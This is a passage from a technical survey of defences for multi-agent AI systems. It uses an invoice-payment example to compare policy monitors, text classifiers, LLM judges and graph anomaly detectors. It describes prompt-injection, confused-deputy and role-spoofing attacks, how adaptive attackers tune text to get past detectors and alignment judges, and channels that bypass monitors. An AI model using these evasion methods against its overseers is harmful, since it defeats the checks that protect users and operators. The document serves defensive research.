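HasApproval(a) :- Covers(p, a).
Deny(a)        :- PaymentCall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The first two rules match a payment with an approval for that invoice and amount, or with a standing approval for that supplier up to a limit. The underscores stand for values that don't matter to the rule. In Case B the register has no matching approval, so `HasApproval` fails and the check denies the payment. Datalog treats whatever it can't derive as false, so a payment call with a missing amount also fails.

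For Case C, the account must be the one that the manager recorded with the approval:

```
AccountApproved(a) :- Covers(p, a), PayTo(p, acct),
                      Pays(a, _, _, _, acct).
Deny(a)            :- PaymentCall(a), not AccountApproved(a).
```

A supplier's email about a new bank account does not change `PayTo`. If the supplier really has changed banks, the manager confirms this, for example by calling a number already on file, and then enters the new account in the register.

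An approval also has to run out once someone has used it. Otherwise, a fake notice of a failed transfer could lead the Coordinator to pay the same invoice twice. One more rule prevents this, provided that `AlreadyPaid` comes from the bank's records:

```
Deny(a) :- Pays(a, inv, _, _, _), AlreadyPaid(inv).
```

Palumbo and colleagues' airline policy is looser on this point. It accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the user messages that led to the action and doesn't tie it to a reservation, so a customer's "yes" to one change could authorize another.

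The company can run these rules when one agent messages another, to catch a bad request early. It should run them again just before the payment tool is used, because the manager may withdraw an approval in between and the Payments agent may not pay exactly what was requested.

### Labels in SEAgent and permitted graphs in ControlValve

SEAgent, the enforcement system from Ji and colleagues, needs less detail about each request because its rules mostly use fixed labels. A tool's labels show what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and how trustworthy and private its results are. An agent is either trusted or "unfiltered", meaning nobody has verified it. In the researchers' tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

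While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of the flows between users, agents, tools and databases, and looks for forbidden paths. Ji and colleagues use this policy against confused deputies:

```
Goal deny
Path agent:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND (B.sensitivity!="LOW")
```

The asterisk matches any nodes in between, so the policy blocks the attack in which an unverified search agent gets the smart-lock agent to open the front door, even though the lock agent is trusted.

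No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark, while 39.14% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. SEAgent's results come from single-agent tests, depend on trustworthy tools and correct labels, and don't cover escalation without an attacker, as in Irregular's wiki break-in. Ji and colleagues worked through one example of a confused deputy, but in their multi-agent benchmark they switched off the labels and policies because the tools were only simulated. Nobody has yet measured how often SEAgent blocks legitimate cooperation between agents.

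One standard SEAgent policy denies sensitive writes that follow unverified external input, so it would block every invoice payment in the payment system. The company could add an exception, since SEAgent applies the most specific matching policy first. Users can also create a permanent exception by choosing to always allow a pattern when SEAgent prompts them. Under deny-overrides, the prohibition would still apply despite such an exception.

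Trying to reduce false alarms can also lead to wrong labels. On single-agent tasks from the API-Bank benchmark, SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before a sensitive action. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted. That would remove the alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so text added by an attacker would also be treated as trusted.

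ControlValve (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2025) restricts the order in which agents call one another. It borrows from *control-flow integrity*, which defends ordinary programs against attacks that run a program's own code in an unintended order. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Burow, Carr and colleagues, 2016) explains that an analysis first maps the legitimate jumps from one piece of code to another, and the defence then blocks all others. ControlValve generates a similar graph of permitted calls between agents, with rules about the context of each call, and stops any run that departs from it.

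A graph like this would block Case A. It would also block the attack in which Triedman and colleagues used a fake file error to get a file executed, if showing a file never requires the code-running agent. Case B follows the normal order from Reader to Coordinator to Payments agent, so only a rule about context could stop it. Burow and colleagues note that the analysis of ordinary programs always allows some jumps that can't legitimately happen. A coordinator that chooses its steps as it goes needs an even more permissive graph, and an attacker can use every additional edge.

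### Compiling a written policy with NOMOS

Most companies keep their rules in a document rather than in Datalog. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns such a document into a check on an agent's tool calls before they run. The compiler splits the text into clauses, and a language model makes five attempts to propose rules for each clause, choosing from a fixed list of conditions and the available tools. Ordinary code then tests every proposal against the tools' descriptions, repairs or rejects the defective ones, and keeps the rules that appear in most of the five attempts.

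For an airline's policy, 29 of the model's 79 proposals had structural defects, and ten rules remained in the end. For a shop's policy, 7 of 53 proposals had such defects, and five rules remained. One clause required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The model's rule for this clause blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. The code repaired the rule by exempting those two.

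The finished gate runs without a language model. It accepts facts only from real tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that the user approved a transfer has no effect. A confirmation expires once the agent has used it, and a retry needs a new one.

Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on τ²-bench with Gemma 26B, a fairly small open model. They checked every state-changing action against a separate, hand-written set of rules. The violation rate fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. The airline baseline drops to 36.8% if one confirmation is allowed to cover a batch of changes, but the reduction is still large.

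On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gate reduced attack success from 46.5% to zero in 288 attacked runs, while benign task completion fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one and revised it once to suit the benign tasks. This makes the zero less impressive than the τ²-bench results, which used the benchmark's own policies.

Their banking rule allows payments only to accounts that the user named or has paid before, so in Case C it would refuse a payment to a new account from a supplier's email. It is weaker than the company's rule in that it doesn't tie the account to a particular approval. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent sent the payment the attacker had asked for to someone the user had paid before. The rule also refused a legitimate request to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. The company's rule would also refuse it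 until the manager had recorded the account.

### Channels outside the check

A reference monitor can't stop an action that doesn't pass through it. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and requests made through two common web libraries, but a program that opens a raw network connection bypasses both. Palumbo and colleagues suggest extending FORGE to cover each additional channel. The company can also run its agents in a sandbox whose only outside connection goes through the monitor, so that an action through a channel FORGE doesn't cover fails instead of going unchecked.

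Agents can also bypass checks on messages through shared memory, as with the Reader's saved note about a supplier's new bank. In the OpenClaw deployment, Palumbo and colleagues gave each agent its own files and memory and let agents communicate only through a single monitored tool. If the company misses such a note, the check in front of the payment tool still blocks the new account.

FORGE can also miss an event because of timing. If one operation starts several tasks at once, some may send messages before FORGE has recorded them, and it may then base its decision on an incomplete graph. Recording events inside those tasks as well fixes this.

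### Wrong or outdated facts

A correct rule gives the wrong answer if it is applied to wrong facts. Palumbo and colleagues warn against identifying a person by message role alone, because other agents and wrapper software may use the same role. In the relabelling attacks by He and colleagues, a rule that accepts confirmations from any user message would have accepted the attacker's assurance as the user's. NOMOS could make the same mistake because it trusts the user's turns. The company avoids it by taking approvals from the register and never from a conversation.

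Careless matching can also create a false fact. In the OpenClaw deployment, one rule looks for the word "approved" in the result of an approval tool. If that tool returned "not approved", the rule would still match. Checking a field that can hold only yes or no is safer.

Facts can also go out of date. Reading the register immediately before each payment catches withdrawn approvals, but permission for a longer action could end while the action is under way. Only the interruption that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for would then stop it. Neither measure helps in Case D, where nobody withdrew the standing approval. Giving standing approvals an expiry date would at least make the manager reconsider them from time to time.

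### Taint that blocks useful work

Because FORGE links each reply to the model's whole context, one untrusted document taints everything the agent does while that document remains in the context. This is why the context-wide policy blocked so much useful work.

The provenance policy eases the problem by checking where each argument came from. An agent that has read an untrusted web page may still send an email if the address appeared in the user's request or a trusted record. Indirect requests are harder to check. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the file's name comes from a tool's listing, so the name's origin can't show whether it is the right file. FORGE takes the criterion from the user's request, works out which file in the listing is the largest, and requires the agent's choice to match. An agent could get around this check by listing the files again after the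 deletion, when the next file would be the largest. FORGE therefore denies the deletion if any listing in the context points to a different file.

Even with these refinements, benign task completion stayed about 21 percentage points below the baseline. Yu and colleagues found a similar tradeoff on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Repairing a rule that had never taken effect reduced successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but benign task completion fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. They attribute nearly all of this drop to legitimate tasks in which the agent acts on something it discovered by reading. Paying invoices is such a task, and the company can use a strict rule only because it keeps a separate record of each supplier's account.

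### Provenance lost in a summary

When an agent summarises an email, the event graph links the summary to everything in the agent's context. The summary stays tainted, but FORGE can't trace each sentence to the supplier or the manager. If the agent saves the summary in a file and another agent loads it through a channel that FORGE doesn't record, the taint is lost too.

SEAgent carries information from one round of work to the next by storing every user query and tool result unchanged, together with its origin, instead of summarizing them. For a new query, a language model selects the relevant entries but may not rewrite them, and SEAgent restores their links in its graph. When Ji and colleagues tested this memory on API-Bank, correctness on tasks with two tools fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. It rose slightly on tasks with one tool and by about 11 points on tasks with three or more, so the overall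 average fell by less than five points.

Account numbers and invoice numbers are easier to check than prose because an agent normally copies them exactly. A rule can compare the number in the payment call with the register even if agents have reworded the text around it many times. The rule for Case C works this way, so it doesn't need the message's history.

### Policies that a model translated wrongly

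A monitor enforces a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. Palumbo and colleagues tested for such errors by having a language model translate the airline policy into Datalog five times. They required a match between clauses and rules, with none left over on either side. The model then described each rule in words without seeing the original clause, to reveal differences in meaning. Finally, the pipeline compared the Datalog policy's decisions on recorded runs with a model judge's, and revised the policy until they agreed.

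All five translations passed. On three new tasks, however, agents succeeded in 66.7% to 100% of trials under the translated policies, compared with 100% under the hand-written policy. Seven of the eight failures involved the same legitimate cancellation, which the agent completed at least some of the time under four of the translations but never under the worst one. The translated policies had added conditions, such as requiring a reason for every cancellation, although the original required a covered reason only when the customer relied on travel insurance.

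All three cancellations in the recorded runs broke the policy, so a rule against every cancellation would have matched the judge's verdicts equally well. The translator and the judge were also the same model, so the same misreading could affect both without producing a disagreement.

Yu and colleagues look for overly strict rules by replaying sessions of an unprotected agent and counting how many actions in successful sessions each rule would have refused. In a telecom test, the policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The replay flagged this rule because it would have refused 47 of 49 legitimate requests.

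A replay of this kind can't reveal a missing rule. On the retail tasks, 21 of the 40 violations that got past NOMOS fell under two clauses that the compiled rules didn't cover. Someone who knows the policy therefore has to compare it with the rules and test both what the check refuses and what it allows. For the payment system, the tests should include Cases A, B and C, which the check must refuse. They should also include an ordinary approved invoice and a payment to a new account that the manager has confirmed, both of which it must allow.

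## Scoring message content with classifiers

The payment in Case D passes every rule the company has written, although it is for a service the company has cancelled. The only evidence of the cancellation may be in prose, such as an email from the accounts manager. A Datalog rule can't use that email until somebody records the cancellation as a fact. A *classifier*, a model that scores content and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, can score the email's text directly.

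The classifier still needs the email in its input. If the manager cancelled by phone and wrote nothing down, the classifier would raise an alarm only by chance. If the company keeps a list of the services it uses, ordinary code can check invoices against it more reliably than a model can. Scoring content is most useful when the evidence is written down but not in a form that code can check.

### Small classifiers for injected instructions

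The detectors that need the least compute are small language models trained to sort text into harmless and hostile. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes one of these, Meta's PromptGuard 2, as part of an open-source set of guardrails that Meta also uses in production. PromptGuard 2 reads a piece of text, such as a user message or a tool result, and returns a score. It has no information about the user's task or about who is writing to whom. The larger version has 86 million parameters and takes about 92 milliseconds per text on a data-centre processor, and the smaller one has 22 million and takes about 19 milliseconds.

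The first PromptGuard also tried to detect subtler attempts to redirect an agent. It raised too many false alarms because the same sentence can be an attack in one application and a routine request in another. Meta therefore narrowed the second version to explicit *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to make a model abandon its rules. Their signs include orders to disregard earlier instructions and text formatted to look like a system message. Such formatting is a form of role spoofing, and it is fairly easy to detect because it has to resemble that of a real system message.

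A detector's *recall* is the share of hostile messages it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless messages it flags. On a private English test set drawn from different sources than the training data, the larger PromptGuard 2 model reached 97.5% recall at a 1% false positive rate.

Its effect on agents was smaller. On recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models, it reduced attack success from 17.6% to 7.5%, while task completion fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. Chennabasappa and colleagues caution that these runs cover a narrow class of attack.

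In the payment system, PromptGuard 2 could catch a crude injection in a supplier's email. Case D contains no injected instruction, so a low score would be correct. Case B could also get a low score if the supplier's request reads like ordinary business correspondence.

### Judges that check the task or the role

A larger model can compare a message with what the agents are supposed to be doing. LlamaFirewall includes a judge of this kind, AlignmentCheck, which reads the user's objective and the agent's recorded reasoning and actions. If an agent that is planning a trip starts summarising the user's private conversations, AlignmentCheck should report that the agent's goal has changed.

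Chennabasappa and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck on 600 simulated smartphone tasks, half of them with injected attacks. With Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, recall was over 80% and the false positive rate below 4%. On the AgentDojo recordings, AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick reduced attack success to 2.9%, but task completion fell to 43.1%. Adding PromptGuard 2 lowered these figures to 1.75% and 42.7%. The scoring was generous because an alarm at any point in a recording counted as a successful defence, while a live system would need the alarm to come before the harmful action.

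AlignmentCheck judges an agent against the user's task. For role hijacking, the company might prefer to check whether a request fits an assigned role. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. The judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, takes a written description of the agent's function and a single message, then outputs "allow" or "block". It checks the user's request before the agent acts and the agent's reply before the user sees it.

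The researchers built a benchmark of 2,180 messages around four agents, which handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. The hardest messages are requests that would be legitimate for one agent but go to another, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking agent. The table excludes messages that combine a legitimate request with an illegitimate one.

| What the judge receives | Attacks detected | Out-of-role requests detected | Harmless messages blocked |
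|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| List of allowed requests | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Same list, revised after its errors | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| List of forbidden requests only | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Revised allowed list plus forbidden list | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A description of the receiving agent's job is more useful to a judge than a list of known attacks, because a harmless request won't appear on such a list even when it falls outside that job. An owner who has already written an Agent Charter, as in *MAS-Guard*, could give that text to the judge.

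The high scores are partly due to the benchmark's design, because Pal and colleagues based its labels on the same lists of allowed requests that they gave the judge. They report that in production the check blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and allows fewer than 2% of those it should block. These results apply only to messages from outside users, because the check doesn't inspect messages between agents or their intermediate tool calls. At a message edge, the judge would also need the sender's verified role. In Case A, for example, the payment request fits the Payments agent's job, and the problem is that it comes from the Reader.

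Case D passes the role check because the Coordinator's job includes requesting payments. It probably also passes an alignment check, because the manager asked the agents to pay approved invoices. A judge could catch the problem if it had the cancellation email and instructions to look for reasons not to pay. No published test measures how often a judge would catch such a case with that information.

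### Anomaly detectors over the graph of agents

PromptGuard 2 and the LLM judges rely mainly on the content of a message or run. A *graph anomaly detector* also uses the pattern of communication. It represents agents as nodes and their messages as edges, converts the text into lists of numbers, and combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. A trained model then scores how unusual the result is. A message that looks normal by itself may stand out because agents in that position don't usually send messages like it.

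The detectors differ in what they need for training. G-Safeguard learns from examples labelled as normal or attacked, finds harmful agents and cuts them off from the rest, according to *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *G-Safeguard* (2025) covers chains, trees, stars and random networks, and the trained detector also worked on larger groups without retraining. *BlindGuard* (2025) needs no labelled attacks and combines information about each agent, its neighbours and the whole group. Its evaluation used only simulated systems, and it can limit an attack's spread but not prevent the first intrusion.

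*GUARDIAN* (2025) also uses earlier rounds to judge whether a message is unusual. Its experiments cover invented facts that grow as agents repeat them, and errors that a malicious agent or a tampered message introduces. Detecting these problems differs from detecting a request that its sender had no right to make.

Shi and colleagues object that detectors of this kind act too late. An agent that has already sent confidential data to an outsider can't get it back, and cutting the agent off also removes whatever useful work it was doing. Their own detector, SAIGuard, scores a message before the receiver acts on it:

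1. It converts each agent's role, memory, tools and history into numbers, and adds the new message to the receiver's.
2. A graph neural network passes the numbers along the links between agents, with each layer standing for one round of conversation.
3. A second model, trained only on normal runs, tries to reconstruct the result.
4. A large reconstruction error, for any agent or for the group as a whole, raises an alarm.

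SAIGuard then blocks the message if it came from outside, or has the sender rewrite it if it was internal. In tests with eight agents running GPT-4o-mini, SAIGuard reduced average attack success across four kinds of attack from 34.6% to 5.4%, compared with 17.4% for G-Safeguard and 20.3% for BlindGuard. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the results may not carry over to the models companies use now.

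Shi and colleagues score the whole group because of a pilot test with six agents. After an attack on one agent's use of tools, no single agent's state differed from normal by more than 3%, but the combined state differed by 51.78%. Some of that gap may arise because the agents' numbers partly cancel when SAIGuard combines them, which would make the normal total small and even a small change to it a large percentage.

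In *Skynet*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) score an entire job instead of a message or an agent. Each step becomes a node that records the agent's role, the type of action, the tool and whether the step succeeded. For training, they alter normal jobs slightly, breaking one regularity at a time, for example by giving an action to an agent whose role doesn't include it. Skynet learns to place the altered jobs far from the normal ones. It then sorts the normal jobs into 150 typical patterns and measures how far a new job is from the nearest pattern.

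On 808 attacked or failed runs from three public benchmarks, Skynet reached 89.36% recall at a 0.89% false positive rate. It did worst on agents' own internal failures and on indirect prompt injection, where the runs look most like normal ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding checks that read content. Case B is an indirect injection that follows the normal sequence of steps exactly, so Skynet would probably miss it. Case D also follows the normal sequence.

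The comparison's data also has a weakness, because the normal runs came from one collection of household, science and shopping tasks, while the attacks and failures came from others. Skynet may therefore have learned differences between the collections that have nothing to do with attacks. GUARDIAN's recall did vary between collections in Zhang and colleagues' tests, from 100% on two of the benchmarks to 18.31% on the third and broadest.

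Wang and colleagues built MAS-Shield to defend against role hijacking and other attacks. It uses the graph only to decide whose output to check, selecting the best-connected 30% or so of agents. Three small models, called sentries, read each selected agent's output and vote to pass or escalate it. One vote to escalate sends the output to a panel of stronger models, which decides by majority. Under a mixture of attacks, MAS-Shield recovered 92.5% of the accuracy the agents had lost.

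That figure measures whether final answers were correct, so it doesn't show how many harmless messages the sentries escalated. The unanimity rule also helps less if the sentries make the same mistakes, which is likely because all three ran Qwen-3-14B. In the payment system, MAS-Shield would check the Coordinator because it has the most connections, and the Coordinator sends the bad requests in Cases B and D. MAS-Shield would probably not check the Reader, which makes the false claim in Case A.

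The strongest results use different data and count different things, so they don't form a ranking.

| Detector | Unit scored | Test data | Model | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 (Chennabasappa and colleagues) | One text | Private English set | 86M-parameter classifier | 97.5% | 1% of harmless texts |
| AlignmentCheck (Chennabasappa and colleagues) | Agent's run | 600 simulated tasks | Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 4 Maverick | Over 80% | Under 4% of harmless runs |
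| Persona Guardrail (Pal and colleagues) | One message | Benchmark of four agents | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.3% | 3.6% of harmless messages |
| SAIGuard (Shi and colleagues) | Incoming message | Memory-poisoning set | Graph network | 99.01% | 1.64% of alarms |
| Skynet (Zhang and colleagues) | Whole job | 808 anomalies, 562 normal runs | Two graph networks | 89.36% | 0.89% of normal runs |

### Thresholds and rare attacks

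A detector raises an alarm when a message's score passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate work. A common summary measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a random hostile message scores higher than a random harmless one. It can hide how bad the tradeoff is because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that no working system could use. On Meta's English test, the first PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.987 and the larger second version 0.98, so the first looks slightly better. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, however, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%.

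Even a 1% false positive rate can be far too high. Suppose the company's agents exchange 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are hostile, and the detector has 95% recall. It catches 95 hostile messages but also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, producing 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. If each alarm took two minutes to review, the company would spend over 330 hours on false alarms to find 95 attacks.

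Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in a 1999 paper on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it. With $\pi$ for the share of messages that are hostile, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

When attacks are rare, $f$ matters much more than $r$. Raising recall to 100% in the example would find five more attacks but would not reduce the number of false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one harmless message in 10,500, which is far below the rate of any detector in the table.

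The problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. Half of the tasks in Meta's test of AlignmentCheck were hostile, so with 80% recall and a 4% false positive rate, 240 of 252 alarms (about 95%) would be real. On the company's million messages, the same detector would produce 40,076 alarms, of which 80 would be real. The low share of false alarms in SAIGuard's row of the table also depends on how many attacks its test contained.

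A larger share of alarms will be real if the company scores only messages where an attack could do harm. If all 100 hostile messages are among 10,000 payment requests, and the detector scores only those requests, it still catches 95 attacks but raises just 99 false alarms. This depends on knowing where an attack could do harm, and the detector will miss attacks in messages it doesn't score.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per message or per job. At 1% per message, a harmless job with 20 messages has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. A detector that stops the job at the first alarm would therefore interrupt nearly one in five such jobs.

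SAIGuard's threshold shows how quickly such chances add up. It comes from the errors $S$ that the detector makes on normal runs:

$$\tau = \mathrm{median}(S) + k \cdot 1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}(S)$$

MAD is the median distance from the median, which a few extreme values barely affect. Shi and colleagues chose $k = 3$ and found detection stable between 2 and 4. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about 0.135% of them would exceed the threshold. But in a group of eight agents, SAIGuard checks nine errors, one for each agent and one for the group, and raises an alarm if any of them exceeds its threshold. If the errors were also independent, the false positive rate would be about 1.2%, and in a group of 80 agents it would be about 10%. Real errors are neither independent nor exactly normal, so an owner has to measure the rate on harmless traffic in a system the same size as their own.

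Zhang and colleagues set Skynet's threshold from a chosen limit on false alarms, using scores from normal training runs. In 562 normal test runs, Skynet raised five false alarms, a rate of 0.89%. With so few false alarms, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2%.

Some evaluations do not use a threshold. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the detector labels the three highest-scoring agents as attackers. This is a convenient way to compare detectors in tests with attackers present, but in a system with no attackers it would mislabel three agents every time.

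### Hijacks that pass alignment checks

The rates so far come from attacks written before the test. In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, the paper that introduced ControlValve, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks that would get past an alignment check, with LlamaFirewall among their targets. Such a check accepts a call to another agent if the call is related to the user's objective and likely to further it. Jha and colleagues produced hijacks that passed even when advanced models did the checking.

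They give two reasons. The first is that the definitions of alignment are brittle. Almost any step can look "related to" or "likely to further" a user's request if the surrounding text describes an obstacle. In the file attack by Triedman and colleagues, running the file was related to the user's request to see it, and would have furthered that request if the fake error had been real. A judge could therefore approve the attack while applying the definition correctly.

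The second reason is that the judge gets only part of the context. In the file attack, it would need the status code that the file-reading agent left out of its report. In Case B, it would need evidence that a supplier wrote the request or that the register has no approval for it. A more capable judge can't recover facts missing from its input. He et al.'s permission reviewer failed for a similar reason when the harness presented an attacker's assurance as the user's.

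Giving the judge more context helps supply missing facts, but it also gives the attacker more places to insert text that the judge will read. Tightening the definition has a drawback too, because a judge strict enough to block every unplanned step would also block sensible recoveries from real errors. Jha and colleagues argue that safety and usefulness fundamentally conflict in systems of this kind. A coordinator is useful partly because it changes its plan when an agent reports a problem, and the file attack takes the form of a reported problem.

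This argument is strongest for open-ended work. The company's invoice process has few legitimate surprises, so a strict definition would interrupt it much less often than it would interrupt a coding agent.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could study each one and keep trying. Attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

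Four of the 12 defenses were detectors that scan text for attacks: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. An automated search submitted an attack, revised it using the detector's score and decision, and tried again. With the detectors protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Using several detectors together didn't stop the attacks.

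The successful texts often contained nothing that looked like an attack. Some presented the harmful step as a routine requirement of the user's own task. A detector that reads only the text can't flag these without also flagging many legitimate instructions, and these detectors already had higher false positive rates than the other defences. The high recall on Meta's test set is consistent with the high attack success here, because the attacks in that set had not been tuned against the detector.

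Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the automated search, access to the detector's scores. A supplier who emails the payment system gets much less feedback, perhaps only whether a payment arrives. This lack of feedback offers limited protection, because anyone can download PromptGuard and practise against it privately. The study also included an online contest with over 500 participants, who had only limited information and feedback. On a selection of the tasks, the contestants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search.

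*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking model observes the defender's earlier replies and changes its approach. The defenders are language models, not small classifiers. On the attacker's first turn, between 0 and 1% of attacks succeeded. A test limited to that turn would make the defenders look almost perfect, but it would miss the danger from an attacker that learns from their replies.

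The people who build detectors acknowledge some of their limits. Chennabasappa and colleagues call LlamaFirewall a final layer of defence, and *BlindGuard* presents its detector as a complement to preventive methods. Pal and colleagues treat the check as something engineers must keep revising as new attacks appear. Revision is a reasonable response to attacks that many people reuse, but it does less against a careful attacker who needs to succeed only once, because it comes after the attack.

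Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. Attackers may find it harder to practise against the graph detectors, because an outsider can't easily copy a company's normal pattern of messages. This remains a conjecture, because the tests of SAIGuard and Skynet described above used existing benchmark attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors.

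### Signs of failure in operation

A detector that responds to wording raises alarms on harmless text that resembles an attack. In the payment system, "please disregard our previous invoice" is a normal sentence from a supplier, but it resembles an instruction to override earlier orders. The log would show alarms clustered around phrases like this, with no unusual payments. The detector can also miss an attack, which raises no alarm. Yang (2026) argues in *AgentTrust* that a general content moderator's verdict on a destructive command depends on the surrounding text, although the command does the same damage in any setting, but gives no measurements. An owner can measure this effect by writing several versions of a harmful request, from blunt to polite, that would all do the same thing, and comparing their scores.

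Paraphrase can hide an attack from a text classifier. A supplier's email might contain a suspicious instruction, which the Coordinator restates as a plain payment task. The task requests the same payment but no longer contains the text that would have raised the score. If the company scores only messages between agents, there may be no sign of the attack until someone notices the payment. Scoring the email too closes part of this gap, since the log will show a high score for the email and a low one for the task, but an adapted attack can look harmless in both. Another approach is to examine the receiving model's internal activations instead of the text.

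Changes to the agents or their tasks cause *drift*, in which the detector's model of normal traffic becomes outdated. Suppose the company adds an agent that handles refunds. An anomaly detector trained before the change would flag the new routes as unusual, and alarms would jump the day the agent started. A role judge with an old list of allowed requests would block refunds. Pal and colleagues found that classifiers trained on particular agents did worse on agents outside their training data. Partly for this reason, the researchers put each agent's function in a written list that people can edit without retraining the model.

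Drift in the other direction is harder to notice. If the company stops letting the Coordinator approve small payments but nobody edits the judge's list, the judge will keep allowing those requests and the alarm rate won't change. Pal and colleagues point out that the alarm rate can't reveal errors by itself, because it mixes correct alarms with false ones. They run a revised list alongside the old one on real traffic, without letting the revised list block anything, and have people examine the cases where the two disagree. People also check a sample of the decisions on which the judge and a stronger model agree, since both can be wrong about the same message.

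## Detecting role confusion inside the receiving model

A text classifier judges a message by its wording, so an attacker can get past it with wording that looks harmless. Another kind of detector examines the receiving model as it processes the message. For each piece of text, it compares the *recorded role*, which the software assigned, with the *inferred role*, which the model assigns internally. If the software recorded an email as tool output but the model processes part of it as a user's request, the email may contain text written to pass as the user's. The detector can flag this mismatch without judging whether the request is harmful.

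### Style as a cue to the speaker

A model reads its context as a single stream of *tokens* (words and fragments of words). In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models identify who is speaking at each point in the stream. They call it *role confusion* when a model treats text as coming from a source other than the labelled one.

Ye and colleagues used *linear probes* to estimate each token's role. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce its estimate. To train the probes, they put passages of web text under five labels in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Only the label varied, so the probes could learn only its effect on the activations. In ordinary conversations, messages labeled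 as user also sound like users, so a probe could learn the style instead of the label.

They then put users' messages from real conversations under a tool label. In four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes still assigned this text an average probability of 76 to 88% of being user text and at most 20% of being tool output. Style and labels evidently affect the same internal signal in these models, and style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

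Style also affects whether models comply with harmful requests. When Ye and colleagues added fake reasoning that imitated the target model's reasoning style to such requests, the attacks succeeded 61% of the time. When another model reworded the reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate fell to 10%.

In a test closer to the payment system, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a secret file. The command stayed the same, but the text around it came from 212 templates, some of which stated that the user had written it. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe assigned the command the lowest user probabilities and 70% of the time when it assigned the highest. The surrounding text could have affected compliance in other ways, but the relationship held even among templates that attributed the command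 to the user. Ye and colleagues left open whether a mismatch between the recorded and inferred roles could be used to detect attacks.

### Real and imitation boundaries

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) built such a detector in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. They use *role spoofing* to mean attacks in which text from an outside source impersonates the user.

Models have a reliable way to keep track of roles. The software marks the start and end of each message with *special tokens* that nobody can insert by typing. If an email contains the text of a special token, the software converts it into several ordinary tokens. A model could therefore find the last real start marker and read the role name that follows it. Edelman and colleagues prove that even a two-layer network can do this.

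Normal training doesn't force a model to learn this rule, because in ordinary conversations the style of a message, anything that looks like a boundary, and the real markers all point to the same role. A model can rely on *content cues* (style and meaning) or *structural cues* (anything that resembles a boundary and a role name) and make almost no mistakes until somebody forges those cues.

To separate the effects of style and structure, Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a quoted snippet came from a tool result. In one version, they merged several real messages into one, so part of the text had the wrong style for its label. In the other, they filled every message with random web text and added imitation markers, so only the structure was misleading. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever misled by the content but failed on the imitation markers. GPT-5.4 was misled more often by content.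 The results depended on the wording of the question, so they don't support a precise ranking of models, but they suggest that style is not the dominant cue in every model.

### How often role spoofing works

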